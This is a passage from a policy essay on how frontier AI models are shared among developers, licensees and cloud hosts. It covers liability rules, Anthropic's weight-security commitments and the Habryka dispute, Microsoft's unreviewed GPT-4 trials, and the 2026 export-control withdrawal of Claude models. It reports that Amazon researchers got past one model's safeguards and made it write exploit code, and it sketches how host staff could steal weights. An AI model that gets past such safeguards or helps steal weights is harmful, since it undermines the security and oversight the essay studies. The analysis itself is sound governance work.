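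An indemnity moves money between firms but does not bind the victim. If a developer owes $50 million and its licensee has promised to indemnify it, the developer still has to pay the victim and then recover the money from the licensee. It may recover little if the licensee is bankrupt. A developer that expects to be repaid has less reason to check how the licensee uses the weights.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model state law that would void contracts passing a frontier developer's liability to other businesses, arguing that such contracts are unfair to smaller firms. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that Congress consider limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities. A complete ban could go too far, because a host that ignores the developer's security instructions should bear more of the cost. The Future of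 Life Institute's draft partly addresses this by setting each firm's share of the cost according to its contribution to the harm.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

In the United States, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The provision mainly targets AI agents that do something nobody asked for, such as breaking into another company's computers.

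The rule might not help the families in the hospital example, because the customer intended the attack. It would fit better if the customer had asked an agent to test one hospital's security and the agent had attacked others on its own. Even then, a court would have to decide whether "developer" means the firm that trained the model or the licensee that weakened it.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" an AI product, so a licensee that does this would count as a developer. Under the Future of Life Institute's model law, the original developer remains the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. A developer that sold the right to fine-tune its model would struggle to argue that fine-tuning was unforeseeable, so it would probably remain the manufacturer.

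The SAFE draft also includes civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congress has not passed the draft, but pressure for some kind of liability law is growing. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on a separate House draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that some senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

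### Many hands or more firms to sue

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. AI deals can create the same difficulty. After the hospital attack, each firm could offer a partly valid defence. The developer could blame the licensee's fine-tuning, the licensee could blame the abilities the developer had trained into the model, and a cloud firm could reply that it only ran the software it received.

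Poor records make this worse. If the host doesn't keep prompts, as is the case with AWS for some Claude models, the families might be unable to show which version the attacker used or whether a filter failed. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the firms that supply an AI system. He also discusses the gap left when the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness.

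The opposing view is that more firms in the chain give victims more chances to be compensated. That view depends heavily on joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any liable firm. Suppose the families lose $200 million, and a court assigns 70 percent of the responsibility to the licensee, 20 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the host. The licensee has only $20 million left.

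| Rule | Licensee pays | Developer and host pay | Families receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays only its share | $20 million | $60 million | $80 million |
| Joint and several liability | $20 million | $180 million | $200 million |

Joint liability also gives the developer a reason to choose careful, insured licensees, since it may have to pay for their mistakes. But a host with 10 percent of the responsibility could end up paying most of the damages. Cloud firms might respond by refusing to host small developers' models, which would leave the market to companies rich enough to cover any claim.

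The EU directive provides for joint liability. LawAI and the Future of Life Institute both recommend it for the United States, where the rules vary by state. Florida, where Garcia sued, largely abolished joint liability for negligence in 2006. In California, it generally covers medical bills and lost wages in negligence cases, but not pain and suffering. So victims harmed under the same deal could be fully compensated in one place but not in another.

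Even where joint liability applies, it covers only firms that are themselves liable, and a host that served the model competently and did not help build it may not be. In deals between large firms such as Microsoft and OpenAI, the risk that one cannot pay is smaller than the difficulty of proving what each did. Having more firms hold the weights is therefore most likely to help victims where courts can order firms to disclose their records, and where a firm that kept no records cannot benefit from their absence.

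The many-hands problem is more serious before any harm occurs. In the hospital example, the families could at least try to sue the licensee after the harm. But neither SB 53 nor the Commission's one-third test would have required the licensee to assess the model after weakening its safeguards, and the developer had assessed a different version. Unless the licence required new tests, the altered model could have reached customers without either firm breaking a frontier-safety rule.

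## Whether safety commitments follow the copies

A developer can promise more than the law requires, for example that it will guard a model's weights against particular attackers or hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. Such a promise binds only the developer. To extend it to another firm that has the weights, the developer has to write matching terms into their contract, and outsiders can rely on the promise only if someone can check whether that firm follows them.

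Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best documented example. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 as the first of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy was specific enough about theft that an outsider accused Anthropic of breaking it by putting Claude in other firms' data centres.

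### The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's hosts

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025. Its ASL-3 security standard applied to models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promised that under this standard it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its list of attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, internal employees and "corporate espionage teams".

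Anthropic made exceptions for state programmes that targeted it specifically and for about ten other groups with resources like a state's. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who had, or could request, access to "systems that process model weights". The policy did not make clear whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

The exclusion of all sophisticated insiders was new in version 2.2, and Anthropic (2026) describes it as "a minor revision" to a footnote. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made the change because it thought the main danger from such a model was that large numbers of people might use it without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, more likely to cause this than a theft.

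#### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI risk, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. His argument had five steps:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at its own hosts.
2. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, so copies of the weights were probably in many of their ordinary data centres. Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too.
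3. A senior executive at one of these firms could order a team to take the weights and help it past the usual controls. The team might alter access records, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of Claude loaded onto a different machine.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic was therefore not protected against some of the attackers on its own list.

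The Microsoft example was weak because Anthropic then hosted the Claude models listed in Microsoft's catalogue on Anthropic's own systems, but the argument works with Amazon and Google alone. The claim about physical access has reasonable support, since academic researchers had already defeated the memory protection on several processors with cheap equipment.

Habryka's argument may be weakest on whether the policy already excluded Google, Amazon and Microsoft, a point Anthropic did not press. The policy excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new attacks using undiscovered software flaws. Habryka replied that a host would not need such an attack, and that a list including Amazon and Google would have to include many more than ten organisations. But the exclusion depended on what a group could do, not on how it carried out a particular theft.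 Few organisations outside government know more about software flaws than Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so Anthropic could plausibly have argued that all three were among the ten.

#### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed Claude, including the cloud. He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant no host could extract the weights, even with senior executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

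Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same argument publicly. He counted people with authorised access as insiders even if another company employed them, citing guidance from the US cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners. His main worry about models at Claude's level of ability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

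Habryka thought that "insiders" naturally meant Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when readers would expect 50 to 100. Under that reading, the policy also seemed to allow Anthropic to send unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive with a request not to use them. Anthropic's changelog supports Habryka's interpretation, because the company justifies the exclusion there by citing "the relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model.

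Karnofsky then explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access. He said he was not sure why the policy instead referred to access to systems that process the weights.

On Karnofsky's narrower definition, a data-centre manager at AWS is not a sophisticated insider, because the manager can reach the machines but probably has no permission to read the weights. Anthropic had therefore promised protection against such a person after all. Karnofsky accepted that the promise covered partners' employees with physical access. His impression was that Anthropic met its standard against them, but he said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security.

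Anthropic gave two different defences. According to Habryka, Clinton said the policy did not cover this threat. Karnofsky later said the policy covered many of the people involved and that the hosts' security was good enough to stop them. Another participant supported Karnofsky's answer by citing AWS's Nitro system and NCC Group's review of it, but that review did not cover the physical security of AWS's data centres.

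#### How likely a theft by a host was

Habryka did not think a host was likely to steal model weights. He guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The 6 percent was for a decision to try, and the attempt might fail.

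The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain, and that the executives involved could go to prison. Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best frontier model, stealing Claude's weights makes having it 10 percentage points more likely, and Microsoft has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 percent of the company's value. Getting caught would have to cost Microsoft more than 30 percent of its value for the theft to lose money on average.

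Getting caught could easily cost that much, because every other customer of Microsoft's cloud would have reason to leave. The example also leaves out the threat of prison. Habryka's comparison with Volkswagen is a better argument. Volkswagen's managers cheated on emissions tests despite enormous risks, which shows that large companies sometimes commit crimes that aren't worth the risk.

Habryka's estimate implied a 94 percent chance that no host would decide to try, so the lack of any publicly reported attempt since then is almost no evidence against it.

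#### What each side established

Habryka showed that the policy did not clearly exclude a host's staff and that outsiders could not confirm that Anthropic was protected against them. He did not show that anyone could take Claude's weights. Whether anyone could depends on private details such as where Anthropic keeps the decryption keys. Clinton and Karnofsky established that Anthropic considered its cloud copies covered by the same standard, but they gave no evidence that the hosts met it. Publishing the details might have helped an attacker.

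Habryka objected mainly that a safety policy was of little use if its authors could interpret it in ways that almost no outside reader would expect. He did not consider the hosting especially reckless. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, and that he was coming to doubt that so much specific detail belonged in the policy.

### What version 3 changed

Karnofsky led the work on version 3, which Anthropic adopted on February 24, 2026. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

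| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A list that included corporate espionage teams | Individuals and small teams at first, and stronger attackers as models improve |
| Copies in a partner's environment | Anthropic had to document how they met the standard | No specific requirement |
| Security against leading state-backed groups | A future commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
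| A model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic implied that it would pause | Anthropic commits to delays only in certain competitive situations |
| Public reporting | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic still commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. The related aim is to keep "individual users and relatively small teams" from becoming much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. A team acting on the orders of Amazon's management would hardly fit that description. Even if nothing has changed in the data centres, Habryka's accusation would therefore be much harder to make against version 3.4.

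Anthropic recommends that developers protect their weights more widely once AI can do the work of its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Developers should then defend their weights even against leading states and limit what their own employees and contractors can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". But it says companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If such a regime covered Google, Microsoft and Amazon, a developer could follow this recommendation without protecting its weights from those hosts. This reasoning is sensible for catastrophic misuse, since a competitor under the same safety rules should be less dangerous. It does not cover commercial theft, or the risk that the competitor then loses the stolen copy.

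#### Who can check a hosting deal

The current policy's clearest link to Anthropic's hosts is its requirement that the Responsible Scaling Officer review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy. This review could extend a safety commitment to the hosts' copies of the weights. For example, the officer could object to a hosting contract that did not let Anthropic inspect the host's security or require the host to report a suspected theft.

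However, the same officer approves deployment decisions and decides how to interpret the policy. Anthropic does not define a "major" contract or commit to publishing the results of contract reviews, so a customer or regulator cannot tell from the policy whether the officer has ever rejected a deal or demanded better terms.

Other checks in the policy apply to hosts only indirectly. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches anonymously, but the policy doesn't describe a way for a host's staff to do so. An AWS engineer who noticed careless handling of Claude's weights would have to rely on AWS's own procedures.

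Outsiders could learn more from Risk Reports, which must describe the security measures for each model they cover and how well those measures work. But Anthropic may redact information to meet contractual obligations to third parties or to protect public safety, and a host's security arrangements could easily qualify on both grounds. Anthropic must disclose any redaction and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full report.

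Anthropic must get an outside expert to review a report only if its models have reached the automated-research threshold and the redactions are significant. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's board, may also request a review. It had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewer would see much more than the public, and could be the first independent person to judge what Anthropic says about its hosts.

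The reports are long and sometimes unflattering to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found that the 186-page August 2026 edition revealed alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose. The blogger came away with a moderately more positive view of the company, assuming it had not left out the worst. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had redacted one incident, although Claude, which read the account, judged it important. Weight security is a small part of the reports. In an earlier edition, Anthropic's appendix on the subject takes up about two of roughly 100 pages.

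Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is also voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under the law, but Anthropic uses a separate document to comply. The state could seek a penalty under SB 53 if Anthropic broke its commitments in that document, but not merely because it had broken the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, at first disliked version 3 but came to see it more favourably. They preferred that Anthropic say honestly what it would do rather than make promises it would not keep, though they warned that it was still "grading its own homework". Both points apply to Anthropic's commitments about cloud hosts. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised more protection from cloud firms than it could publicly demonstrate. It now promises less, so it is more likely to keep its word.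 But outsiders have lost the specific wording that let Habryka challenge it.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before release. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that it had reviewed GPT-4. A joint board should bind a licensee better than a developer's own policy does, because the licensee has agreed to it and helps to run it.

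In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had been told Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

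Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said Microsoft had looked further and found that Bing had run small trials using an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand, though it later approved them.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's correction confirmed its central point. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors had also learned of the missed review by chance, when an OpenAI employee mentioned it to one of them after a long board meeting at which nobody had raised it.

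The trials are the clearest known case of a licensee skipping a safety check on a developer's model, though they were small and there is no public evidence that they caused serious harm. Microsoft had the model and its own users, so it did not need OpenAI's help to start them. OpenAI's directors did not know about the trials, so they could not object in time. Microsoft's first denial also suggests that its spokesperson could not easily find out which model had been running in one of the company's products.

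One case cannot show how often licensees do this, but it does show that an approval requirement is weak if the licensee can run the model without approval. A developer could strengthen the requirement by withholding the decryption key until the board approves, if the licensee does not already have a usable copy. Without such a technical lock, the least cautious holder can release a model before the others have finished checking it, which is the danger Bostrom and colleagues describe.

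The companies' published summaries of their 2025 and 2026 agreements do not mention the joint board, even in connection with the guardrails clause.

### The hosts' own frameworks

A host might also have its own safety commitments. Amazon and Microsoft published frameworks for frontier models in February 2025, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has had one since 2024. All three wrote their frameworks mainly as developers.

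Amazon's central promise is not to deploy "frontier models developed by Amazon" that exceed certain risk thresholds and lack appropriate safeguards. The promise does not cover Claude on Bedrock, because Anthropic developed Claude. AWS applies other rules to Claude, including monitoring for misuse, but these do not commit Amazon to assess whether Claude is too dangerous to offer.

Microsoft's framework describes tests for early signs of dangerous abilities during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. A host that receives a finished model from another developer has missed the chance to test it during pretraining. Microsoft could still test the model before offering it. But it is unclear how the framework would apply to an OpenAI model that Microsoft had fine-tuned, since both companies would have helped develop it.

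Google DeepMind's framework sets out levels of dangerous ability and recommends security measures for each. It is written for Google's own models and does not set up a separate process for Claude or GPT on Google Cloud. Google could decide that Gemini needed stronger protection at a certain level without committing to the same for a competitor's equally capable model.

The gap is smaller in practice than on paper because Google has its own valuable weights to protect, and some of the staff, buildings and security tools that protect Gemini probably protect Claude too. Better defences against foreign spies, for example, could protect both models. But these shared defences do little to protect Claude from Google itself, since Google's management controls them.

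Leaving safety work on hosted models to their developers has some advantages. The developer knows its model best, and having every host repeat the same tests would be wasteful. Conflicting standards could also delay a security fix. But this arrangement relies on an unpublished contract to pass the developer's commitments on to the host. Hosts could improve it simply by stating in their frameworks that they will meet the developer's security standard for any frontier weights they hold, and by letting an outside auditor check.

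### What a pause binds

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced or described several delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them as voluntary first steps towards rules that governments should impose on all frontier developers. The delays affect different models and activities, and each leaves other firms free to do different things.

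| Anthropic's decision | What it delays | What a host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining its next model in January at the earliest, instead of November | A model that does not exist yet | Train its own models |
| Pause general release until misuse classifiers improve | New frontier models ready for sale | Keep selling existing Claude models |
| Limit employees' use of a frontier model during further testing | Anthropic's internal work | Whatever its contracts already allow |
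| Wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones | Some of Anthropic's own research | Use its own models for research immediately |

Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wants the time to improve alignment and "the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It has also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects. The delay does not affect the Claude models that customers already use.

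Anthropic can keep this commitment without its hosts' cooperation. Amazon and Google have the chips, but they presumably lack the complete code, data and plans needed to train the next Claude model. The security benefit, however, depends on the hosts because Anthropic trains its models on rented machines. If Anthropic improves security only on its own systems, the new weights could still be exposed in a host's data centre.

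Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were not good enough, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A host that may only serve Claude cannot sell a model that Anthropic has not supplied. The FTC found a contract that effectively stopped a developer from favouring its own service. Even a contract like that should allow this pause, because Anthropic is withholding the models from general customers everywhere.

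#### If a licensee already has the model

A pause is much weaker if another firm already has the weights and broad rights to use them. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model in 2027, finds that its misuse filters are inadequate and postpones the release. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's research rights would normally cover the unreleased model. If Microsoft had a copy, it could test and study the model, and perhaps use it to improve its own models, while OpenAI waited. The published terms do not settle whether Microsoft could also sell it to customers.

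OpenAI might withhold the weights, or Microsoft might agree to wait, particularly if a disaster would damage both companies. In either case, the public could not tell from OpenAI's announcement of a pause alone that every holder had stopped.

Anthropic's 14-day wait has the same limit. It applies to Anthropic's research, so a licensee with its own copy would not have to observe it unless its contract said so. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

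Limits on how firms use finished models may slow AI progress more than a single late start to training. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because other research continues. A 14-day wait on using finished models, if kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

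Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days that would restrict the use of a new frontier model to improve future ones. The proposal's wording does not limit this restriction to the firm that trained the model, so a law written the same way could also bind a licensee. If the law applied only to "developers", a licensee with a copy could continue research that the developer had to postpone.

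## Government orders as tests of who can withdraw a model

When a developer pauses a model, other firms that already have the weights may be able to keep using it. Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 tested how far a developer can prevent this. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, which disappeared from its own service and from other companies' clouds within hours. Earlier in the year the Department of War had broken with Anthropic over limits on military use, although it had versions of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off.

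### The June export-control order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick told Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, carried by News Times, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

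The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

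The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the technique could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but this claim is specific enough for the government or Amazon to check.

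Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand. Kessler said this type of letter did not require such a review.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On June 30, 18 days after the original letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next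 day.

### How the models went offline

Public notices give a rough timeline for the evening of June 12.

| Eastern Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the letter |
| About 6:50 p.m. | Anthropic's deadline, if it ran from receipt of the letter |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announced the suspension on its own services |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announced the suspension on Bedrock |

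Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reported that Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic and AWS announced the suspension 36 minutes apart, both within about four hours of the letter's arrival. Either access ended well before the companies posted their notices, or the 90 minutes started after the letter arrived.

AWS runs the copies of Claude on Bedrock, so it had to act there. In its notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS said that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. The government had addressed the order to Anthropic, which passed it on. AWS had good reasons to cooperate, since US export law also penalises firms that knowingly help others break it, and AWS did not want to lose Claude over two models that had been on sale for three days.

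The models also went offline at firms further down the chain. GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned site for programmers, removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant the same day. On June 30, Anthropic promised to restore access on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", so both had also lost the models, though exactly when is not known. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found Fable 5 working on Bedrock again on July 1.

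#### Whether any copy stayed in use

There is no public report of anyone outside Anthropic using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 between the suspension and the first exemptions. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April. This was not a failed recall, because Anthropic's statement on the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it shows that an order naming particular versions can leave a closely related model running.

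The case of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, is harder to interpret. Some of its analysts lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions "under prior arrangements". An official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's security testers had lost access because their authority to use the model came through Anthropic's early-access programme. That explanation is consistent with Anthropic switching the model off remotely or with the testers losing permission to use a model that still worked.

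Suspending a model is also different from deleting it. Lutnick had required a licence for exports and transfers, and neither Anthropic nor AWS announced that anyone had erased the weights. AWS probably kept its copies of Fable 5 in storage during the suspension. The model's quick return to service doesn't prove this, because Anthropic could have sent the files again in under an hour. If AWS did keep them, the order stopped people from using the model but didn't reduce the risk of theft.

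#### What a refusal would look like

The June withdrawal is good evidence that a developer can recall a model from large American cloud firms when the law supports the recall and the firms are willing. It is little evidence of what would happen if a host refused, since AWS's notice shows that Anthropic had to ask AWS to switch off the copies on Bedrock.

If a host refused to withdraw a model, the developer would be left with slower options. It could withhold later models, go to court and, if it controlled the decryption keys, stop the host from starting new copies. If the host was outside the United States, its government might tell it to keep the model running. A host might also delay because its customers depended on the model. None of these difficulties arose in June, when the model was three days old and customers had had little time to come to depend on it.

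The episode also showed that a host can start a recall. Amazon's researchers supplied the evidence that led the government to remove Fable 5 from every cloud, including those of Amazon's competitors. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites analysts who suspected commercial motives, since Amazon sells rival models. But a responsible host should report suspected flaws, and some reports suggested that Amazon had told Anthropic first. The public evidence does not establish Amazon's motives. Whatever they were, a host that can test a partner's model may influence that model's future without a contractual right to withdraw it.

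### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Department of War wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic thought would include fully automated killing and mass surveillance of Americans, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on those uses. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all government agencies to stop using Anthropic's services, according to Engadget's *The NSA is reportedly using Anthropic's new model Mythos*. The Department of War blacklisted the company in March as a "supply chain risk".

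Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the department's ban at an early stage, reasoning that blocking it would make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. The Slop's *US blacklisted Anthropic AI, NSA kept using it* described a split result in which Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts and defence contractors had to certify that they did not use its technology in military work, but Anthropic could still work for other agencies. In California, each side asked a federal district court to decide the case without a trial, and the court's ruling on those requests contains the clearest evidence about who controls a delivered model.

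#### What Anthropic can do after delivery

US procurement law defines "supply chain risk" as the danger that an adversary might sabotage a system or secretly add an unwanted function to it. So it matters whether Anthropic can tamper with Claude, or turn it off, once the model is running on classified systems.

The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could do neither. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it posed no threat, but the department did not contest the point, even though it had strong reason to produce evidence of a hidden switch. The finding is therefore more convincing than a company's assurance. Anthropic also cannot monitor a delivered model, because it cannot see the department's prompts.

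Anthropic still has some influence over a delivered copy through how it trained the model. A model trained to refuse certain requests may still refuse them on a classified network, and the department would have to retrain it or find wording that avoids the refusals. Anthropic could also try to hide an unwanted behaviour in a replacement model. The department and its cloud providers reduce this risk by testing each replacement before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The court's finding therefore reduces the concern about sabotage much more for models already in place than for future ones.

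#### How long the department took to leave

The department's own attempt to stop using Claude was slow. In mid-June, about three months after the blacklisting, it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had posted the day before that the department had kicked Anthropic out "forever". According to The Slop, CNBC reported that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the blacklisting. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was also using Mythos Preview by April.

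AWS and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in an evening, while the department needed months to replace most of its use of Claude, even though it wanted to. This was partly because Fable 5 was newer and nobody had built much around it yet. A recall order for a model that hospitals or armies had used for a year would meet more resistance, even from holders with no objection in principle. After its experience with Claude, the department announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

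### Moving weights abroad

The June order was the first use of US export controls against access to a running AI model. Seventeen months earlier, the government had tried to control the weights themselves.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Eighteen close allies got easier terms, and countries under arms embargoes faced an almost complete ban. The rule did not apply to models whose weights anyone could download. A developer distributing a closed model through a cloud host might have needed a licence to put a copy in the host's data centre abroad.

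The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, and did not replace it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it only as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. If the rule was never formally rescinded, a later administration could revive it faster than it could write a new one. In practice, no general licence requirement for closed weights appears to have been in force by August 2026.

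The government can still act against a particular company by sending an "is informed" letter, like the one to Anthropic, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Lutnick relied on one power that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and another that covers items foreign military intelligence might obtain.

#### Weights or access

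How far those powers reach is uncertain. Rozenshtein argues that weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so a control on weights would affect foreign engineers at a developer, and presumably at the companies that host its models. It would not affect a customer in Paris who sends Claude a question, because the weights never leave the server.

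The June order covered that customer as well. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on these grounds. Lutnick later withdrew the order, so the court may no longer need to rule.

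Whether remote access counts as an export matters for any firm that distributes a model through several clouds. If it does, the government can cut off customers everywhere with one letter to the developer, as happened in June. If only the weights count, the government could restrict where copies go, but a foreign customer could keep using a model running in Virginia.

### Copies as insurance against being cut off

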